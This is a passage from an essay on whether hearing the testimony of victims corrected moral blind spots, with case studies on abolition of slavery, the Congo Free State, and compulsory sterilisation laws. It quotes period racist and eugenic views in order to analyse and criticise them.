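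Weld's success is some evidence against the claim that silencing caused the error, because he could show readers what slavery did to people's bodies with hardly any testimony from its victims. The advertisements even contradicted the story of the contented slave, since contented people do not run away in such numbers. Weld wrote that "every man knows that slavery is a curse", so he evidently thought his readers were wrong only about how masters treated their slaves. Yet he did not think white evidence was enough. He wrote to a fellow abolitionist that additional Black speakers would do more in three months to "kill prejudice" than the movement had done so far.

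### Anderson's account of moral bias

Anderson thinks that people with unaccountable power over others find it very hard to tell what is right from what they want, and that good arguments seldom correct this. Her main example in *Moral bias and corrective practices* (Anderson, 2015) is the American debate over slavery. White abolitionists appealed to the Golden Rule and to the equality of all people before God. Slaveholders accepted the same principles but denied that they ruled out slavery, so the principles did not settle the debate.

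Opponents of slavery could be biased too. In the Prindle Institute interview, Anderson discusses the Marquis de Condorcet, a French philosopher who held that slavery violated human rights but wanted to end it over decades. Yet he demanded equal rights for women immediately. The philosopher Agnes Tam recounts Anderson's explanation in *Why Moral Reasoning is Insufficient for Moral Progress*, a critique of Anderson's work. In that explanation, Condorcet imagined freed people forming mobs and taking revenge, and he had never had to answer to any of them.

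Anderson's remedy is contention, which means complaining about the rules, demanding changes and disrupting how the rules normally work. Enslaved people did this when they ran away, broke tools or published their stories. She argues that each act showed the powerful that people did not accept the system, and made this harder to ignore than a treatise would have. On this account, a narrative is one form of resistance among several and would have achieved little alone. In *Pragmatism and Moral Progress* (2023), Anderson uses the same idea to decide what counts as progress. If a society changed its norms through a process that reduces bias, we have some reason to think the new norms are better, and we don't have to assume in advance which norms are right.

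Her best evidence may come from after emancipation. As Tam retells it, production fell and freed people refused to work long hours. They were growing their own food, recovering from injuries and spending time with their families. They were also avoiding having a boss, which white people admired in each other. White abolitionists saw the lower production and shorter hours and concluded that freed people were lazy or unfit for freedom. These abolitionists had condemned slavery for years, and many had presumably read narratives by people who had lived in it, yet they still had a blind spot about what those people wanted to do with their freedom.

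Anderson can be criticised for drawing a general law from a single case, since her 2015 argument rests largely on American abolition. She has studied Britain, Haiti and Jamaica elsewhere, but these cases are also part of the history of Atlantic slavery, so they are hardly independent tests. Animals and young children have never organised mass resistance, yet many countries have laws to protect them, so contention by the victims cannot be necessary for every moral improvement. However, a group that is protected without being heard may not get what it would have asked for.

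Tam disputes Anderson's reading of the British campaign against the slave trade between 1787 and 1807, arguing that enslaved people did not take part on equal terms. Cugoano, Equiano and a few others formed a group called the Sons of Africa, but nearly everyone who signed petitions or boycotted sugar was white. Cugoano was an outlier because he wanted to abolish slavery itself, while the movement attacked only the trade. Tam also denies that most Britons were in moral error. She thinks they already believed slavery was evil but tolerated it because British society expected them to, until campaigners persuaded them that it dishonoured the nation. Even Newton, Anderson's chief example, may have changed his mind before the campaign began.

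If Tam is right, there was little moral blindness in Britain for testimony to correct. But slave traders published accounts of comfortable ships, which they would have had little reason to do if the public knew the truth and did not mind. In 1831 Prince was still meeting English people who thought slaves were happy. Many Britons probably disapproved of slavery in general but were mistaken about what it was like, and that kind of mistake can keep people from acting on their disapproval.

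### Britain

No one surveyed readers before and after they read Equiano or Prince, so we have to judge the narratives' effect from rougher evidence. Equiano's book went through nine editions in his lifetime, and Prince's *History* went through three in 1831. Pringle sold a cheap edition of the *History* for a shilling, or sixpence each for 25 or more, so that antislavery societies could hand it out. The number of editions shows that people wanted to read these books, but many buyers must have already opposed slavery.

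Petitions come closer to measuring opinion. In 1792 Parliament received 519 petitions against the slave trade, with about 390,000 signatures. In 1833 it received more than 5,000 against slavery, with over a million signatures. *The Movement*, a student history website, quotes the historian Seymour Drescher's estimate that a fifth of British men over 15 had signed a petition for abolition. The petitioners might have learned about slavery from a narrative, a sermon or one of Clarkson's pamphlets. Quakers and evangelical Protestants did much of the organising, and many of them believed slavery was a national sin that God would punish.

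Enslaved people in the colonies affected events more directly. In 1791 they revolted in Saint-Domingue, France's richest colony, and forced an end to slavery there without having to persuade their owners. They founded Haiti in 1804. The revolt also frightened many British politicians and probably delayed abolition of the slave trade. In the British colonies of the 1820s, enslaved people complained to magistrates about beatings and stolen rations, and officials and abolitionists in London used the case files. Pringle cited such reports to persuade readers that Prince was telling the truth, so her story drew some of its credibility from other enslaved people's testimony.

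Tens of thousands of enslaved Jamaicans rebelled in the last days of 1831. The colonial authorities killed hundreds of them, and white mobs attacked missionaries they blamed for the rebellion. Some of the missionaries went to Britain and testified before Parliament. In 1832 the planters lost many of their seats in Parliament through electoral reform, and in August 1833 Parliament passed the Abolition Act. So much happened in these two years that one cannot isolate what Prince's book contributed.

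Historians also disagree about whether Britain ended slavery for economic reasons. Eric Williams argued in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944) that Britain gave up slavery as the West Indian economy declined. Drescher replied that the slave trade was still profitable and growing when Parliament banned it in 1807, and Tam agrees with him. The planters, at least, did not free the people they enslaved for moral reasons, since Parliament paid slave owners £20 million in compensation.

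Christopher Brown, a historian of the British Empire, says on the 80,000 Hours podcast that slaves attacked slavery in many civilisations, but no lasting moral campaign against it took hold until eighteenth-century Britain. If he is right, slaves' resistance was not enough to bring about abolition without allies who were willing to listen.

### The United States

American slave narratives sold well, though less well than white authors' books about slavery. Douglass's *Narrative* sold about 5,000 copies in its first four months, less than a quarter of Weld's total for the same span, and about 30,000 by 1860. Harriet Beecher Stowe's novel *Uncle Tom's Cabin* (1852) sold some 300,000 copies in the United States in its first year. Stowe, who was white, drew on published slave narratives, so her novel brought some of their content to far more readers. She also told those readers that denying slaves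 "all legal right of testimony" made every owner a despot.

Most slaveholders never had to face this evidence. In 1835 a mob in Charleston burned abolitionist mail. From 1836 to 1844 the House of Representatives set aside antislavery petitions without discussing them, and in 1837 it resolved that slaves had no right to petition. This was silencing on a large scale, but the representatives who forbade discussion presumably feared what it would lead to, which looks more like self-interest than a blind spot. Some northerners did not want to listen either. When Sarah Grimké went door to door with a petition in New Jersey, a Methodist woman told her that she would rather sign one to have all the slaves hanged than set free.

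Britain had been different because the people who decided lived far from the plantations and mostly owned no slaves, so campaigners could win by persuading enough of them. In the United States, slaveholders held seats in Congress, ran their own states and were willing to fight. Douglass spent nineteen months in Britain and Ireland from 1845 and appeared about three hundred times. Anderson-Davis describes how this revived an antislavery movement that had largely stalled since 1833. His British audiences could send money and put pressure on American churches, but they had no vote in Congress.

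It took a civil war to end slavery. Narratives and Stowe's novel may have hardened northern opinion against the spread of slavery and so helped elect Abraham Lincoln in 1860, but most northerners went to war to save the Union. Enslaved people then fled to Union lines in such numbers that the army had to decide what to do with them, and about 180,000 Black men served in the Union army. Anderson counts their service as part of the moral argument, because it showed white people who had thought Black people unfit for freedom that they were wrong. Jacobs's book came out in Boston three months before the fighting began, too late to do much to bring the war about. In 1862 she went to Washington to work among refugees from slavery and sent reports on their condition to northern newspapers.

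## 1890–1913: African testimony on the Congo Free State

Twenty years after the United States abolished slavery, King Leopold II of Belgium was promising to suppress it in central Africa and to allow free trade there. In 1885 a conference of powers in Berlin recognised him as ruler of a new country, the Congo Free State. According to *The making of the Congo question* (Bevernage, 2018), Belgium's only formal legal tie to the colony was that they shared a king.

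From the early 1890s Leopold's government took as much ivory and wild rubber out of the Congo as it could. It claimed almost all the land, let private companies exploit large parts of it, and made the inhabitants pay tax in labour, nominally forty hours a month. Macalpine's *Abstract of the Report of the Commission of Enquiry*, written in 1906 for the Baptist Missionary Society, says that in practice the tax often took nearly all of a person's time. Companies kept armed African guards, known as sentries, in the villages. When men brought in too little rubber, company agents flogged them or locked up their wives, and sometimes the men were shot.

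In 1903, a villager described gathering rubber to a British consul. *On The Shoulders Of Giants . . . 'The Casement Report'*, a modern reprint of part of the consul's report, identifies the villager only as N N. He said that filling twenty baskets took ten days and that "when we were late we were killed". The men had to go further and further into the forest to find rubber vines. The women had to give up their fields, and people starved. The only pay was cloth and a little salt, which went to the chiefs, not the men who did the work.

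### The first complaints

George Washington Williams, a Black American veteran of the Civil War, visited the Congo in 1890 and wrote Leopold an open letter. He accused the king's government of cheating chiefs out of their land and trading in slaves, and he asked the powers to send an international commission to investigate. Leopold did not appoint a commission of inquiry until 1904.

In April 1891 a gaunt young man handed part of a letter to James Johnson, an African clergyman in Lagos, then a British colony. Four of a party of 396 labourers in the Congo had signed it, and they wanted the British authorities to get them home. In *African Testimony in the Movement for Congo Reform*, Burroughs calls it the first written appeal against the Congo Free State's methods signed by Africans. The letter has disappeared, and nobody seems to have recorded the name of the man who carried it.

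Johnson questioned the messenger and seven other men who had come back. They had signed contracts in Lagos to work as mechanics. Their employers left them without shelter for about six weeks on the wharf at Matadi, the port where the Congo railway began. When six of them asked for housing, the company chained them together by the neck. Company employees beat four of the Lagos men so badly that they died. One of the four, Samuel Vincent, accused his attackers before he died: "Murder, master you kill me". The men also told Johnson that someone had been intercepting their letters, which explains why this letter was incomplete and had no address.

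The authorities in Lagos held an inquest, at which another worker, Tom Thomas, showed his scars. The British government then changed the rules for recruiting West Africans to the Congo and strengthened its consular presence there, but took no further action. According to Burroughs, it justified this restraint partly by questioning the workers' reliability. Some officials may really have doubted them, but Britain also had diplomatic reasons not to quarrel with Leopold, and doubting the witnesses gave it a respectable excuse.

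Later writers paid these men little attention too. E. D. Morel, who founded the Congo Reform Association and led the British campaign against Leopold, gave them a minor part in his books and cited their legal cases mainly to criticise the Foreign Office. Two twentieth-century historians, L. H. Gann and Peter Duignan, dismissed them as mercenaries. Burroughs argues that the whole campaign depended on Africans, many of whom took great risks to bring evidence to missionaries and investigators, and that histories of it left out much of what they did.

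### Epondo's hand

In 1903 the British consul, Roger Casement, travelled up the Congo River to see conditions for himself. His report, published in *Correspondence and Report from His Majesty's Consul at Boma* (Casement, 1904), relied heavily on what villagers told him. The British government removed names, places and dates from the copy it gave the Congo government, and the published text uses letters in place of witnesses' names. This may have protected the witnesses from reprisals, but it also hid who they were.

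Casement could investigate only one accusation of mutilation on the spot. One More Voice's *Note of Information Taken in the Charge of Cutting Off the Boy*, a digital edition of his record, describes the inquiry. In the village of Bossunguma he met Epondo, a boy of 14 or 15 whose left hand was missing. The wound had scarcely healed. Epondo accused a sentry called Kelengo, and said he had been shot in the arm first and had felt the cut. Several men said they had seen it happen, and about forty people shouted that Kelengo was guilty. Casement put the question to Kelengo six times without getting a plain answer. Kelengo then suggested that an earlier sentry might have done it. Everybody laughed when he said he had never seen the boy before.

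Casement took Epondo to the nearest senior official. He later wrote that the case seemed to leave no doubt about the sentry's guilt, and he treated it as a reason to believe other accusations he had not had time to check. The Congo government sent a prosecutor, Gennaro Bosco. Casement's volume reprints Bosco's transcripts and the government's reply.

On 7 October Bosco questioned Epondo at an English mission. Epondo said that Kelengo had cut off his hand and that no wild boar had bitten him. Bosco ordered the boy to follow him to Mampoko, where Bosco had taken evidence from the rubber company's director three days earlier. Epondo repeated his accusation there the same day and denied that his neighbours had put him up to it. The next day a series of villagers told Bosco that a boar had torn off the hand during a hunt. Epondo then said that he had lied, that a boar had done it long ago, and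 that a chief had told him to blame Kelengo so that the English would free the village from rubber work. Nine days later he repeated this retraction to an English-speaking missionary.

Some of the evidence supports the retraction, or at least Kelengo's innocence. Villagers told Bosco that Kelengo had been in Bossunguma for four months, while a missionary had heard that Epondo lost his hand about six months before. The villagers plainly hated rubber work and had a motive to exaggerate. But Epondo changed his story only after an official had taken him away from the mission, and his wound had scarcely healed in September, which does not fit an accident long ago. An earlier inquiry by a Congo army lieutenant had partly confirmed the charges. Several of Kelengo's accusers had fled, which Bosco took as a sign that they had lied, although a chief told him they were hiding out of fear. A different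 sentry may have cut off the hand.

The Congo government used the retraction against the whole report. It argued that if Casement's best case was false, the rest of his evidence could not be conclusive, and that the stories he had not checked were worth even less. This was a weak inference, though Casement had invited it by relying so heavily on one boy. The government also quoted a missionary who had called the Congolese "impudent liars". Yet its case for clearing Kelengo rested almost entirely on the word of Congolese witnesses, including a chief who first denied meeting Casement and then admitted it. Prejudice alone would have discredited both sets of witnesses, but the government believed Africans when their evidence suited it.

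Even with photographs, which seemed to offer proof that did not depend on an African's word, viewers still needed African testimony to know who was responsible. In May 1904 a man called Nsala came to the mission at Baringa with the hand and foot of his small daughter, Boali, whom sentries of the rubber company Abir had killed. The English missionary Alice Seeley Harris photographed him sitting on the veranda and looking at them. Reformers printed the picture in their pamphlets and showed it at public lectures. Viewers could see the hand and foot, but had to rely on Nsala and his neighbours to know that Abir's sentries had killed the child. The same was true of Epondo, whom missionaries had photographed with his stump in full view.

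### The king's Commission

Under pressure, mostly from Britain, Leopold appointed a Commission of Inquiry in July 1904. He chose a Belgian prosecutor, Edmond Janssens; a Swiss lawyer, Edmund de Schumacher; and an Italian judge, Giacomo Nisco, who already worked for him in the Congo. Starting in October, they spent four and a half months there. Like later truth commissions, they collected testimony about a pattern of abuse, but they answered to the ruler whose government they were investigating. They held most of their hearings on the deck of a steamer, dressed in black and scarlet gowns, beside soldiers with fixed bayonets.

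At Baringa, Lontulu, the leading chief of the Bolima country, brought twenty witnesses and 110 twigs, each standing for a person killed for rubber. He explained that the longest twigs were for chiefs and the others for men, women and children, according to Papers Past's *The Congo, Horrors*, a New Zealand newspaper report from April 1905. He gave scores of names. Other chiefs brought eighteen twigs and thirty-four. John Harris, Alice's husband, then presented about 200 murders from four or five villages and said he could go on. The chairman replied that they had heard enough and that they accepted rubber collectors had killed hundreds of people in the district.

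King Leopold had picked the Commission's members himself, and most of them left Europe expecting to clear him. Bevernage found their papers full of startled notes and exclamation marks. Their change of mind is good evidence for the report's fourth step, that hearing the people who had been wronged changed judgement, although the members also heard missionaries and read official documents.

Their published report, however, hardly quotes Africans. It states that a Congolese man has a different notion of truth from Europeans, tells questioners what he thinks they want to hear, and cannot place past events in time. Janssens told a newspaper that children were the best witnesses in the Congo because a Black person's intelligence declined after the age of 14. These are judgements about a whole race, so they closely fit Fricker's definition of testimonial injustice. They were also poor descriptions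 of the witnesses. When Casement asked how long ago Epondo had lost his hand, two villagers dated it by the digging of clay for a steamer landing.

The Commission's report mentions the chiefs' bundles of sticks, including one chief's claim of 120 murders, but does not state how far the commissioners believed them. It then cites a document that, in the commissioners' view, left no doubt about the harm sentries did. According to Macalpine's abstract, this was a list from Abir's director showing that villagers had killed or wounded 142 of the company's sentries in seven months. The Commission thus treated the company's count of its casualties as firmer evidence than the chiefs' count of their own dead, even though its chairman had accepted the substance of what the chiefs said. Perhaps the commissioners believed the witnesses but feared that Leopold's supporters would ridicule a report that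 rested on African testimony.

If so, the precaution did not work. A socialist newspaper asked why the Commission had made the voyage if the witnesses were so unreliable. Catholics whose missions the report criticised replied that the Commission itself had said Africans told questioners what they wanted to hear.

### How many testified, and who could read it

The Commission took about 370 statements from Congolese people, government agents and missionaries, according to Bevernage, who gives no separate total for the Congolese. The Congolese depositions were written down in French translation and are much shorter than those of white witnesses.

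The Congo Free State government published the Commission's report in November 1905 without the depositions. Hansard (1905) records that in March a member of the British Parliament had asked for the substance of the African witnesses' testimony. The minister, Earl Percy, did not know how much the Commission would print. Missionaries passed some testimony to the Congo Reform Association, which published it without waiting for the official release. The resulting 96-page *Evidence laid before the Congo Commission of Inquiry* (1905) made it harder for the Commission to deny what it had heard. The Commission's own archive stayed sealed until the mid-1980s. In this case, the eighty-year gap in the public record came from withholding testimony that officials had already taken down.

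Witnesses had testified under a promise of protection. According to Macalpine, the authorities later seized and transported prominent Baringa witnesses, ostensibly for bringing in too little rubber. In August 1905 a missionary there wrote that former sentries were boasting of their return to the towns whose people had testified against them.

### Why Belgium took over

The men running the rubber trade already knew what was happening, even without African testimony. Agents who appeared before the Commission did not try to refute the charges against the sentries, and Abir's director called the sentry a "necessary evil". Leopold corrected the report himself before publication and paid for favourable press coverage. These men feared what the public would think, and self-interest and indifference explain their conduct better than a moral blind spot does.

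Many newspaper readers in Belgium were probably less well informed, and some remained so after the report. Most large Belgian papers announced that the report had disproved the stories of white men cutting off hands, because it blamed the mutilations on an old African custom. Casement had written that the practice was not a custom before white men came, and that soldiers mutilated people on their superiors' orders.

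In parliament, the report did more damage to Leopold. When opponents raised the atrocities in 1903, the Belgian foreign minister answered that he was "talking law" and that Belgium could not interfere in an independent country. By February 1906, Leopold's critics could cite his own Commission to show that the Congo's laws went largely unenforced. Félicien Cattier, a law professor, argued that immediate annexation was the only honourable course. Belgium annexed the Congo in November 1908.

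The Belgian historian Jean Stengers credited the Commission's moral courage with leading directly to annexation. Bevernage thinks its influence was less direct. Many Belgians had opposed taking the colony because they feared the expense or a revolt, not because they objected to colonial rule. In his account, the report helped shift the argument from Leopold's guilt to how to run a colony well. People began to speak of "the Congo question", as they spoke of the labour question, and called for experts on African customs to help answer it. Arthur Vermeersch, a Catholic critic of Leopold, wrote that counting the abuses barely addressed the problem. The socialist leader Emile Vandervelde moved from opposing colonies to demanding a better-run colony.

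Foreign pressure, above all from Britain, probably did most to force Leopold out, and the Commission's report made his rule hard to defend at home. Both drew on African testimony, without which Casement's report and the reformers' pamphlets would have had little substance. But annexation also suited Belgium, which could save its reputation and gain a colony without putting its king on trial. John Harris had expected that the Commission's evidence would be enough to send those responsible to the gallows, but after the report hardly anyone in Belgium asked whether Leopold deserved to escape judgement.

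The Commission had proposed abolishing the sentries and ending the companies' power to coerce people, but it wanted to keep forced labour as a tax. It held that the Congolese disliked work and understood only force. Macalpine asked in a footnote whether the Congolese had not appealed for justice against force all along the commissioners' route. The commissioners had believed the Congolese about killings but would not accept their judgement of the work itself. Medina's distinction applies here, since the witnesses supplied facts and white officials decided what the facts meant.

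Belgium phased out the rubber tax between 1910 and 1912 and brought in taxes payable in money. The worst of the killing had ended, and the Congo Reform Association dissolved in 1913. In 1917 the colonial government began forcing villagers to grow cotton. Officials continued to flog people with the chicotte, a hippopotamus-hide whip, until shortly before independence in 1960.

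## From 1907: patients and disabled people under sterilisation laws

In March 1907 Indiana's governor approved the first American state law to make sterilisation compulsory for some people in state custody. According to the Indiana Historical Bureau's *1907 Indiana Eugenics Law* (2007), the law covered criminals, rapists, "idiots" and "imbeciles", the last two then medical terms for people with intellectual disabilities. Its supporters believed in eugenics, the idea that governments could improve a population by controlling who had children, and blamed heredity for poverty, crime and mental illness. An influential early source was a study of poor Indianapolis families by the preacher Oscar McCulloch, who wrote in 1881 that Robert Ross had seduced all his daughters. But a local charity's case history described Ross as sober and very industrious, and his employer and minister agreed.

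Another governor halted the operations in 1909, and in 1921 Indiana's supreme court struck the law down because it denied people due process. Indiana's replacement law of 1927 let patients appeal to the courts, and Virginia's law of 1924 required a hearing. These patients had a right to speak that competency rules had denied to Black witnesses, but they had great difficulty getting anyone to believe them.

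A diagnosis of insanity or "feeble-mindedness" is partly a judgement about the patient's own judgement. If she says she is well, her doctor can reply that such patients seldom know they are ill. If she loses her temper, he can record that she lacks self-control, and if she agrees with him, she confirms the diagnosis. But a sane woman locked up by mistake would also be angry and insist she was sane. Her protest is therefore poor evidence of illness, and a doctor who treats it as a symptom makes it impossible for her to prove him wrong.

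### The Mallory family

In September 1916, police in Richmond, Virginia, arrested Willie Mallory at home while her husband George was away working at a sawmill. They accused her of keeping a disorderly house, or brothel. *Three Generations, No Imbeciles* (Lombardo, 1985) quotes her account of the mental examination that followed. A doctor asked whether she could tie her shoes, and whether a picture of a dog showed a dog or a lady. He then said, "I can't get that woman in", and a probation officer suggested writing that she was "unable to control her nerves". Mallory and two of her daughters went to the Virginia Colony for Epileptics and Feebleminded, where the superintendent, Albert Priddy, sterilised her and one daughter, Jessie.

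George Mallory wrote to Priddy to demand the return of his other daughter, Nannie, who was 14. He asked what business Priddy had operating on his wife and child without his consent, and warned of trouble if Priddy operated on Nannie. Priddy called the letter insulting and threatening. Although Mallory had no diagnosis, Priddy replied that if he wrote again he would have him "arrested and brought here too".

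The Mallorys found a lawyer, and the courts released Nannie and the younger children because officials had not followed the legal procedure for taking them. Willie Mallory also sued Priddy for $5,000. Priddy said that she had asked for the operation and would probably have died without it, and the jury sided with him. But the judge reportedly warned him to stop sterilising patients until the law changed, and a fellow superintendent later recalled that the suit had frightened all of them into stopping. Priddy continued more cautiously, giving "pelvic disease" as the reason for the operations.

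Priddy also asked for a law to protect him. Legislators laughed at the first bill, which got one vote. In 1923 Virginia was short of money, and the state hospital board and the governor agreed that sterilisation would let crowded hospitals discharge patients. Priddy's friend Aubrey Strode, a lawyer, drafted a new bill, which passed in March 1924 with only two votes against it. Lombardo thinks the recession did more than eugenic theory to get the bill passed.

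### Carrie Buck

Strode advised testing the law in court before any doctor used it. For the test case, Priddy chose Carrie Buck, an 18-year-old from Charlottesville whose foster parents, the Dobbses, had her committed when she was unmarried and pregnant. He put her mental age at nine and alleged a record of "immorality, prostitution, and untruthfulness". The charge of untruthfulness gave anyone who read her file a reason not to believe her. Her mother, Emma, was already a patient at the Colony, and Priddy claimed that Carrie's baby, Vivian, was defective too.

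At the trial in November 1924, Buck's lawyer, Irving Whitehead, called no witnesses. Seven of the other side's eleven witnesses either had never met Buck or would not give an opinion on her mental condition. Harry Laughlin, a prominent eugenicist, gave a deposition without examining her, relying on what Priddy had told him by post. Whitehead did not produce her school records, which show that she reached the sixth grade and that a teacher rated her conduct and lessons "very good". He also did not question the Dobbses. They had said at one point that Buck's symptoms began when she was ten or eleven, and at another that they had noticed them from birth, although she came to live with them at three or four.

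Buck could have told the court how she became pregnant. In an interview with Lombardo in 1982, she said that Mrs Dobbs's nephew had raped her while Mrs Dobbs was away. We have only her word for this, given almost sixty years later, but it fits the other evidence. A trial witness confirmed that Mrs Dobbs had been away because of illness, and Vivian was born the following March. The rape would also explain why the family wanted Buck out of sight. When Strode asked her at the Colony's hearing whether she had anything to say, she replied, "No sir, I have not, it is up to my people." Lombardo thinks she trusted others to protect her. She may also have been frightened, or not have understood what the Colony planned to do.

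Whitehead had served on the Colony's board and proposed its first sterilisations, and one of its buildings was named after him. His client was opposing the Colony in court, but Lombardo found minutes from December 1925 recording that Whitehead and Strode appeared together before its board and told the members that the case was in "admirable shape" to go to the Supreme Court. Lombardo concludes that Whitehead lost on purpose.

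In May 1927 the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the law by eight votes to one. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote in the Court's opinion, reprinted in Encyclopedia Virginia's *Buck v. Bell* (1927), that "Three generations of imbeciles are enough", though even Priddy had not graded Carrie or Emma that low. Holmes also counted sterilisation among the "lesser sacrifices, often not felt to be such by those concerned", without citing anyone who had undergone it.

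Holmes relied on the trial court's findings, so the one-sided record may have misled him, but Whitehead had no such excuse. After the ruling drew protests, he asked for a rehearing and pointed out for the first time that medical authorities disputed the benefits of sterilisation. The Court refused, and Priddy's successor, John Bell, sterilised Buck that October. The Colony then sent her out to work as a domestic servant. Vivian made her school's honour roll before dying of an infection at eight. Carrie lived until 1983 and was an avid reader.

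### How many people

Lombardo puts the total number of sterilisations in the United States at about 60,000, including more than 8,300 in Virginia. Teaching American History's *Buck v. Bell* (1927) puts it at almost 70,000, with about 20,000 of them in California.

In the Canadian province of Alberta, a Eugenics Board approved sterilisation in 4,725 of the 4,800 cases it considered between 1929 and 1972. Surgeons sterilised 2,832 people according to *Leilani Muir versus the Philosopher King* (Wahlsten, 1997), or 2,822 according to the Law Commission of Canada. Japan sterilised about 25,000 people under its eugenic law between 1949 and 1996.

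*Regering och riksdag var anmärkningsvärt passiva* (2000), an article in the medical journal Läkartidningen, reports 63,000 sterilisations in Sweden from 1935 to 1975. Most were coerced in the first twenty years, but from the mid-1950s most were voluntary, so the total is larger than the number of people the state forced.

### Leilani Muir

Leilani Muir grew up in Alberta with a mother who starved her and wanted to be rid of her. In July 1955, shortly before she turned 11, her mother placed her in the Provincial Training School for Mental Defectives. Nobody had given her an intelligence test. A psychiatrist who had seen her earlier thought her problem was emotional. The superintendent, L. J. le Vann, was asked on the admission form for facts he had observed that indicated mental deficiency. He wrote, "Pleasant looking child. Talks easily and volubly."

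Two years later Muir appeared before the Eugenics Board. A 1937 change in the law allowed the board to sterilise "mental defectives" without consent, and it spent five minutes or less on each case. According to her file, she was doing very well in school, but she was impudent and quick-tempered and "finds it hard to take correction". The file also listed an IQ of 64, from a test she had taken the week before in an unfamiliar city. The board ordered her sterilisation. In January 1959 surgeons cut her fallopian tubes and removed her healthy appendix, having told her only about the appendix.

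Muir did not know she had been sterilised, so she could not protest. She left the school in 1965, married, and spent years trying to find out why she could not conceive. In 1989 a psychologist tested her IQ at 89. She sued, and Alberta admitted sterilising her wrongfully but fought over how much to pay. In 1996, after a four-week trial, Justice Joanne Veit awarded her C$740,780 and called the damage "catastrophic". By 1999 more than 950 others had filed claims, according to Lexpert, and the province settled for a total of C$142 million and expressed "profound regret".

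Muir won partly by showing that the diagnosis was wrong. Veit found that Muir had always had normal intelligence. Wahlsten notes that the courts had yet to decide what Alberta owed people who did have intellectual disabilities. A court can believe someone like Muir and still assume that an accurate diagnosis would have justified the operation. Lombardo saw the same danger in his work on Buck, and wrote that he did not mean to approve of surgery on people who did fit the law's description.

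### Sweden and Japan

In 1997 the journalist Maciej Zaremba described Sweden's programme in the newspaper *Dagens Nyheter*. Armstrong (1997) reported in *Thousands of women sterilised in Sweden without consent* that the health minister condemned the operations as barbaric and promised an inquiry. Maria Nordin, one of the women, then 72, said in the Los Angeles Times' *Sterilization Effort in Sweden for Racial Purposes Is Revealed* that officials had considered her educationally inferior when she was simply a child without glasses. She told the same newspaper in *A Victim of Sweden's Pursuit of Perfection*, "I carry a hatred that never leaves my heart". Her words are hard to reconcile with Holmes's view of what such people felt.

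People had complained before. The Swedish government's *Redogörelse för steriliseringsfrågan i Sverige åren 1935–1975 och regeringens åtgärder* (2001), a report to parliament, records that the government considered 38 claims between 1983 and 1997. It paid 17 of them, in cases where officials had broken the rules of the time, and paid nothing to claimants whom the state had sterilised lawfully.

From July 1999 a new law paid 175,000 kronor to anyone who met one of several conditions, such as never having signed a consent form, having lived in an institution, or having agreed in order to get an abortion or permission to marry. The inquiry had recommended the same sum for everyone because assessing each person's suffering would depend too much on how well they could now express it and on what officials had once written in their files. It also advised against having the national health board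 handle the claims, because the board had approved the sterilisations and many victims distrusted it. The government had expected to pay between 500 and 1,000 people, but by the end of 2000 it had approved 1,413 claims.

The Supreme Court of Japan's *Case seeking state redress* (2024) describes a 1953 notice from the health ministry that allowed some sterilisations against a person's wishes, using restraint, anaesthetic or deception if there was no other way. Later notices told prefectures to do more operations because they were missing their targets. Other cases formally required consent, but doctors did not always get it from the patient. In 1960 a mother took her deaf daughter to hospital the day after the daughter's pregnancy was discovered. Doctors aborted the pregnancy and sterilised the daughter, and they treated the mother's consent as the consent of both the daughter and her partner.

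The officials who wrote the 1953 notice knew that people objected and had decided that the objections did not matter. This looks more like indifference than ignorance. A United Nations committee recommended compensation in 1998, but Japan answered in 2006 that it was not considering any for operations that had been legal. Victims began suing in 2018. In 2019 parliament offered each of them 3.2 million yen, but the government kept arguing in court that their claims had expired under a 20-year time limit.

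On 3 July 2024 the Supreme Court ruled that the sterilisation provisions had been unconstitutional from the start, and that relying on the time limit was an abuse of rights. It found no grounds for expecting the plaintiffs to have sued promptly. PILA's *Japanese Supreme Court rules in favour of forced sterilisation victims* (2024) reports that one of them, Kita Saburo, had said he did not want to die still wishing for an apology. In October parliament passed a law that pays 15 million yen to each person sterilised and 5 million to a spouse. Several of the plaintiffs were deaf and one had cerebral palsy, so unlike Muir they did not have to show that doctors had misdiagnosed them.

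### What kept the programmes going

The evidence here supports the first two of the four steps well. Buck and Muir knew facts about their own lives that would have undermined the case against them, and the people deciding that case either never heard those facts or ignored them. It is harder to show that this is why sterilisation lasted, because critics could attack the science without hearing from any patient. In the 1920s the British doctor R. Langdon-Down pointed out that most people with "mental defects" had apparently normal parents, and Britain never made sterilisation compulsory. Leading American scientists rejected eugenic claims in 1936, but Alberta's board continued for another 36 years, so it might well have ignored its patients' testimony too.

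Some members of the board were probably sincere. Cairney reports that after Muir's victory, a doctor who had served on the board still said its decisions had rested on the best scientific advice available. If she believed that, meeting each patient for a few minutes had not corrected her blind spot. Others involved in sterilisation had practical motives. Muir's file suggests that the school wanted to avoid the trouble of a pregnant inmate, and Priddy testified that he could place about half his young women of average intelligence as servants if they would not come back pregnant.

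Silence probably mattered more for the public. Alberta's board met in private and published little beyond the number of cases. In 1969 the press reported that silterised women had made "surprisingly articulate" requests for help to restore their fertility. The word "surprisingly" shows how little people had expected of them. Two university professors then reviewed the law and called it a disgrace to Canada. The government still supported the law but lost the 1971 election, and the new legislature repealed it in 1972. The women's requests helped start the criticism, though nobody can say how much they affected the vote.

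Elsewhere, most of the testimony came too late to stop the sterilisations. Virginia repealed its law in 1974, Sweden replaced its own in 1976, and Japan dropped its eugenic provisions in 1996. The lawsuits and inquiries changed how governments described the sterilisations and how much compensation they paid.

### How doctors weigh patients' word today

The psychiatrist Paul Crichton and the philosophers Havi Carel and Ian James Kidd argued in 2017 that psychiatric patients are especially vulnerable to testimonial injustice, because of stereotypes about mental illness and because doctors trust test results and observed behaviour more than what patients tell them. Some evidence for this comes from general medicine. Guy Shefer and colleagues interviewed emergency staff in England for a study published in 2014, and the staff described cases in which they or their colleagues had wrongly put a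 physical symptom down to a patient's mental illness. They blamed stigma for some of these mistakes, but also crowded departments and patients' difficulty giving a clear history.

Doctors also tend to take a bleaker view of disability than many disabled people do. In a survey of 714 American physicians that Lisa Iezzoni and colleagues published in 2021, 82 per cent said people with significant disabilities have a worse quality of life than other people. Yet in interviews that Gary Albrecht and Patrick Devlieger published in 1999, 54 per cent of people with serious disabilities called their own quality of life good or excellent. Both groups could be right, since people can be worse off on average and still mostly content. But a doctor who assumes a patient's life must be bad may not believe her when she says it isn't.

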